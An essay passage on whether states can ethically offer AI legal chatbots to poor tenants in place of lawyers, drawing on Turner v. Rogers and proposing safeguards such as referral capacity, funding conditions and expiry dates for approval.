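Wood distinguished between interfering with a deal and redistributing resources so that nobody needs to accept a bad one. A tenant with a free lawyer can ignore a mediocre chatbot. People who find the chatbot's low standard unfair therefore have a strong argument for funding lawyers but a weak one for banning the chatbot.

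People who object to offering poor tenants a tool that fails in 35% of cases may be judging its provider too harshly. Leaving those tenants without help, when they fail in 60% of cases on their own, may be at least as wrong, even though that failure isn't linked to any company.

Judging AI by the help poor people get now does not justify a tool that leaves them worse off than no help at all. Simshaw notes that some online legal services are predatory or deceptive, and banning those services helps the people with the fewest alternatives.

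### What people are owed without a right to a lawyer

The entitlement baseline can still apply in civil cases, where the law usually guarantees no lawyer. People in these cases can have a right to a fair procedure, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Rogers* (2011).

A South Carolina court had ordered Michael Turner to pay $51.73 a week in child support. By the time of a hearing in 2008 he was $5,728.76 behind. Neither he nor the child's mother had a lawyer. When the judge asked if he had anything to say, Turner talked about his drug use, his broken back and his claim for disability benefits. The judge asked him no follow-up questions and sent him to jail for 12 months.

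A court may not jail someone for this kind of civil contempt if they can't pay, so the crucial question was whether Turner could. The judge never answered it and left the line about ability to pay on the order form unmarked.

The Supreme Court held that Turner had no automatic right to a lawyer, even though he faced jail. It considered what he stood to lose, how much other safeguards would reduce the risk of a wrong decision, and the reasons against requiring a lawyer. One of those reasons was that a lawyer for only one parent could make the hearing slower and less fair. But where the other parent has no lawyer either, the state must still use adequate safeguards, such as:

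- telling the defendant that ability to pay is a critical issue
- using a form or something similar to collect his financial information
- letting him respond to questions about his finances at the hearing
- making an express finding that he can pay

Turner had neither a lawyer nor these safeguards, so jailing him was unconstitutional. The decision was 5–4, but the four dissenters agreed with the majority that he had no right to a lawyer, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Finds No Automatic Right to Counsel*. They would not have considered the other safeguards.

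AI could help with some of this. A chatbot could have told Turner before the hearing that the case depended on whether he could pay, and helped him list his income and debts. It couldn't have made the judge listen to him or decide whether he was able to pay.

A state might go further and argue that, because it provides a good chatbot, it doesn't owe people like Turner a lawyer. By the Court's reasoning, the strength of that argument would depend on the evidence that the chatbot prevents wrong decisions. The Court did not decide what the state owes when the opponent is the government or the case is unusually complex.

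Tenants have a weaker legal claim to a lawyer than Turner did, because the Court has presumed a right to one in civil cases only where someone could be locked up. But most landlords in Los Angeles have lawyers, so the concern for keeping the two sides equal favours the tenants. The legal minimum in a rich city's eviction courts is therefore likely to be much lower than London's standard of what the community could reasonably provide.

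### Safeguards against a permanent second tier

The conditions that Wendler and colleagues proposed for medical trials can be adapted to legal AI. A state would presume that someone with a serious legal problem should have a lawyer. It would accept software instead only if it really couldn't provide a lawyer, the software suited local people's problems and clearly benefited them, and nobody lost help they already had.

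The state should also make clear that using a chatbot doesn't count as having a lawyer. A court shouldn't deny a tenant extra time or a patient explanation because she used a chatbot, and the state shouldn't stop counting her among people with unmet legal needs for that reason. Otherwise, a state could report that it had closed its justice gap without hiring anyone.

Referring chatbot users to a human helps only if a human is available. Suppose the chatbot sends legal aid the 100 of its 1,000 users with the hardest cases. At 12.4 hours each, they would need 1,240 hours of a lawyer's time, or about 60% of one full-time job. This is much less time than representing everyone would take. But an office that already turns away half of its applicants might turn away 50 of these 100 people, so the state would have to pay for the extra hours. Evaluators should also test whether the chatbot refers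 the right people, since current models are much better at explaining the law than at directing someone to a local service.

To guard against cuts, a state could approve an official chatbot only on the condition that legal aid funding at least keeps pace with inflation. A legislature could still repeal the condition, but it would have to do so publicly.

An expiry date on the approval would help keep a stopgap from becoming permanent. A state could approve the chatbot for two years on the ground that tenants have no lawyers, then measure again what help tenants have and what help the state could reasonably provide. If lawyers had become affordable by then and the state still hadn't hired them, it should explain why and set a date for hiring them. The chatbot should stay available in the meantime, because tenants shouldn't lose help over the state's failure to hire anyone.
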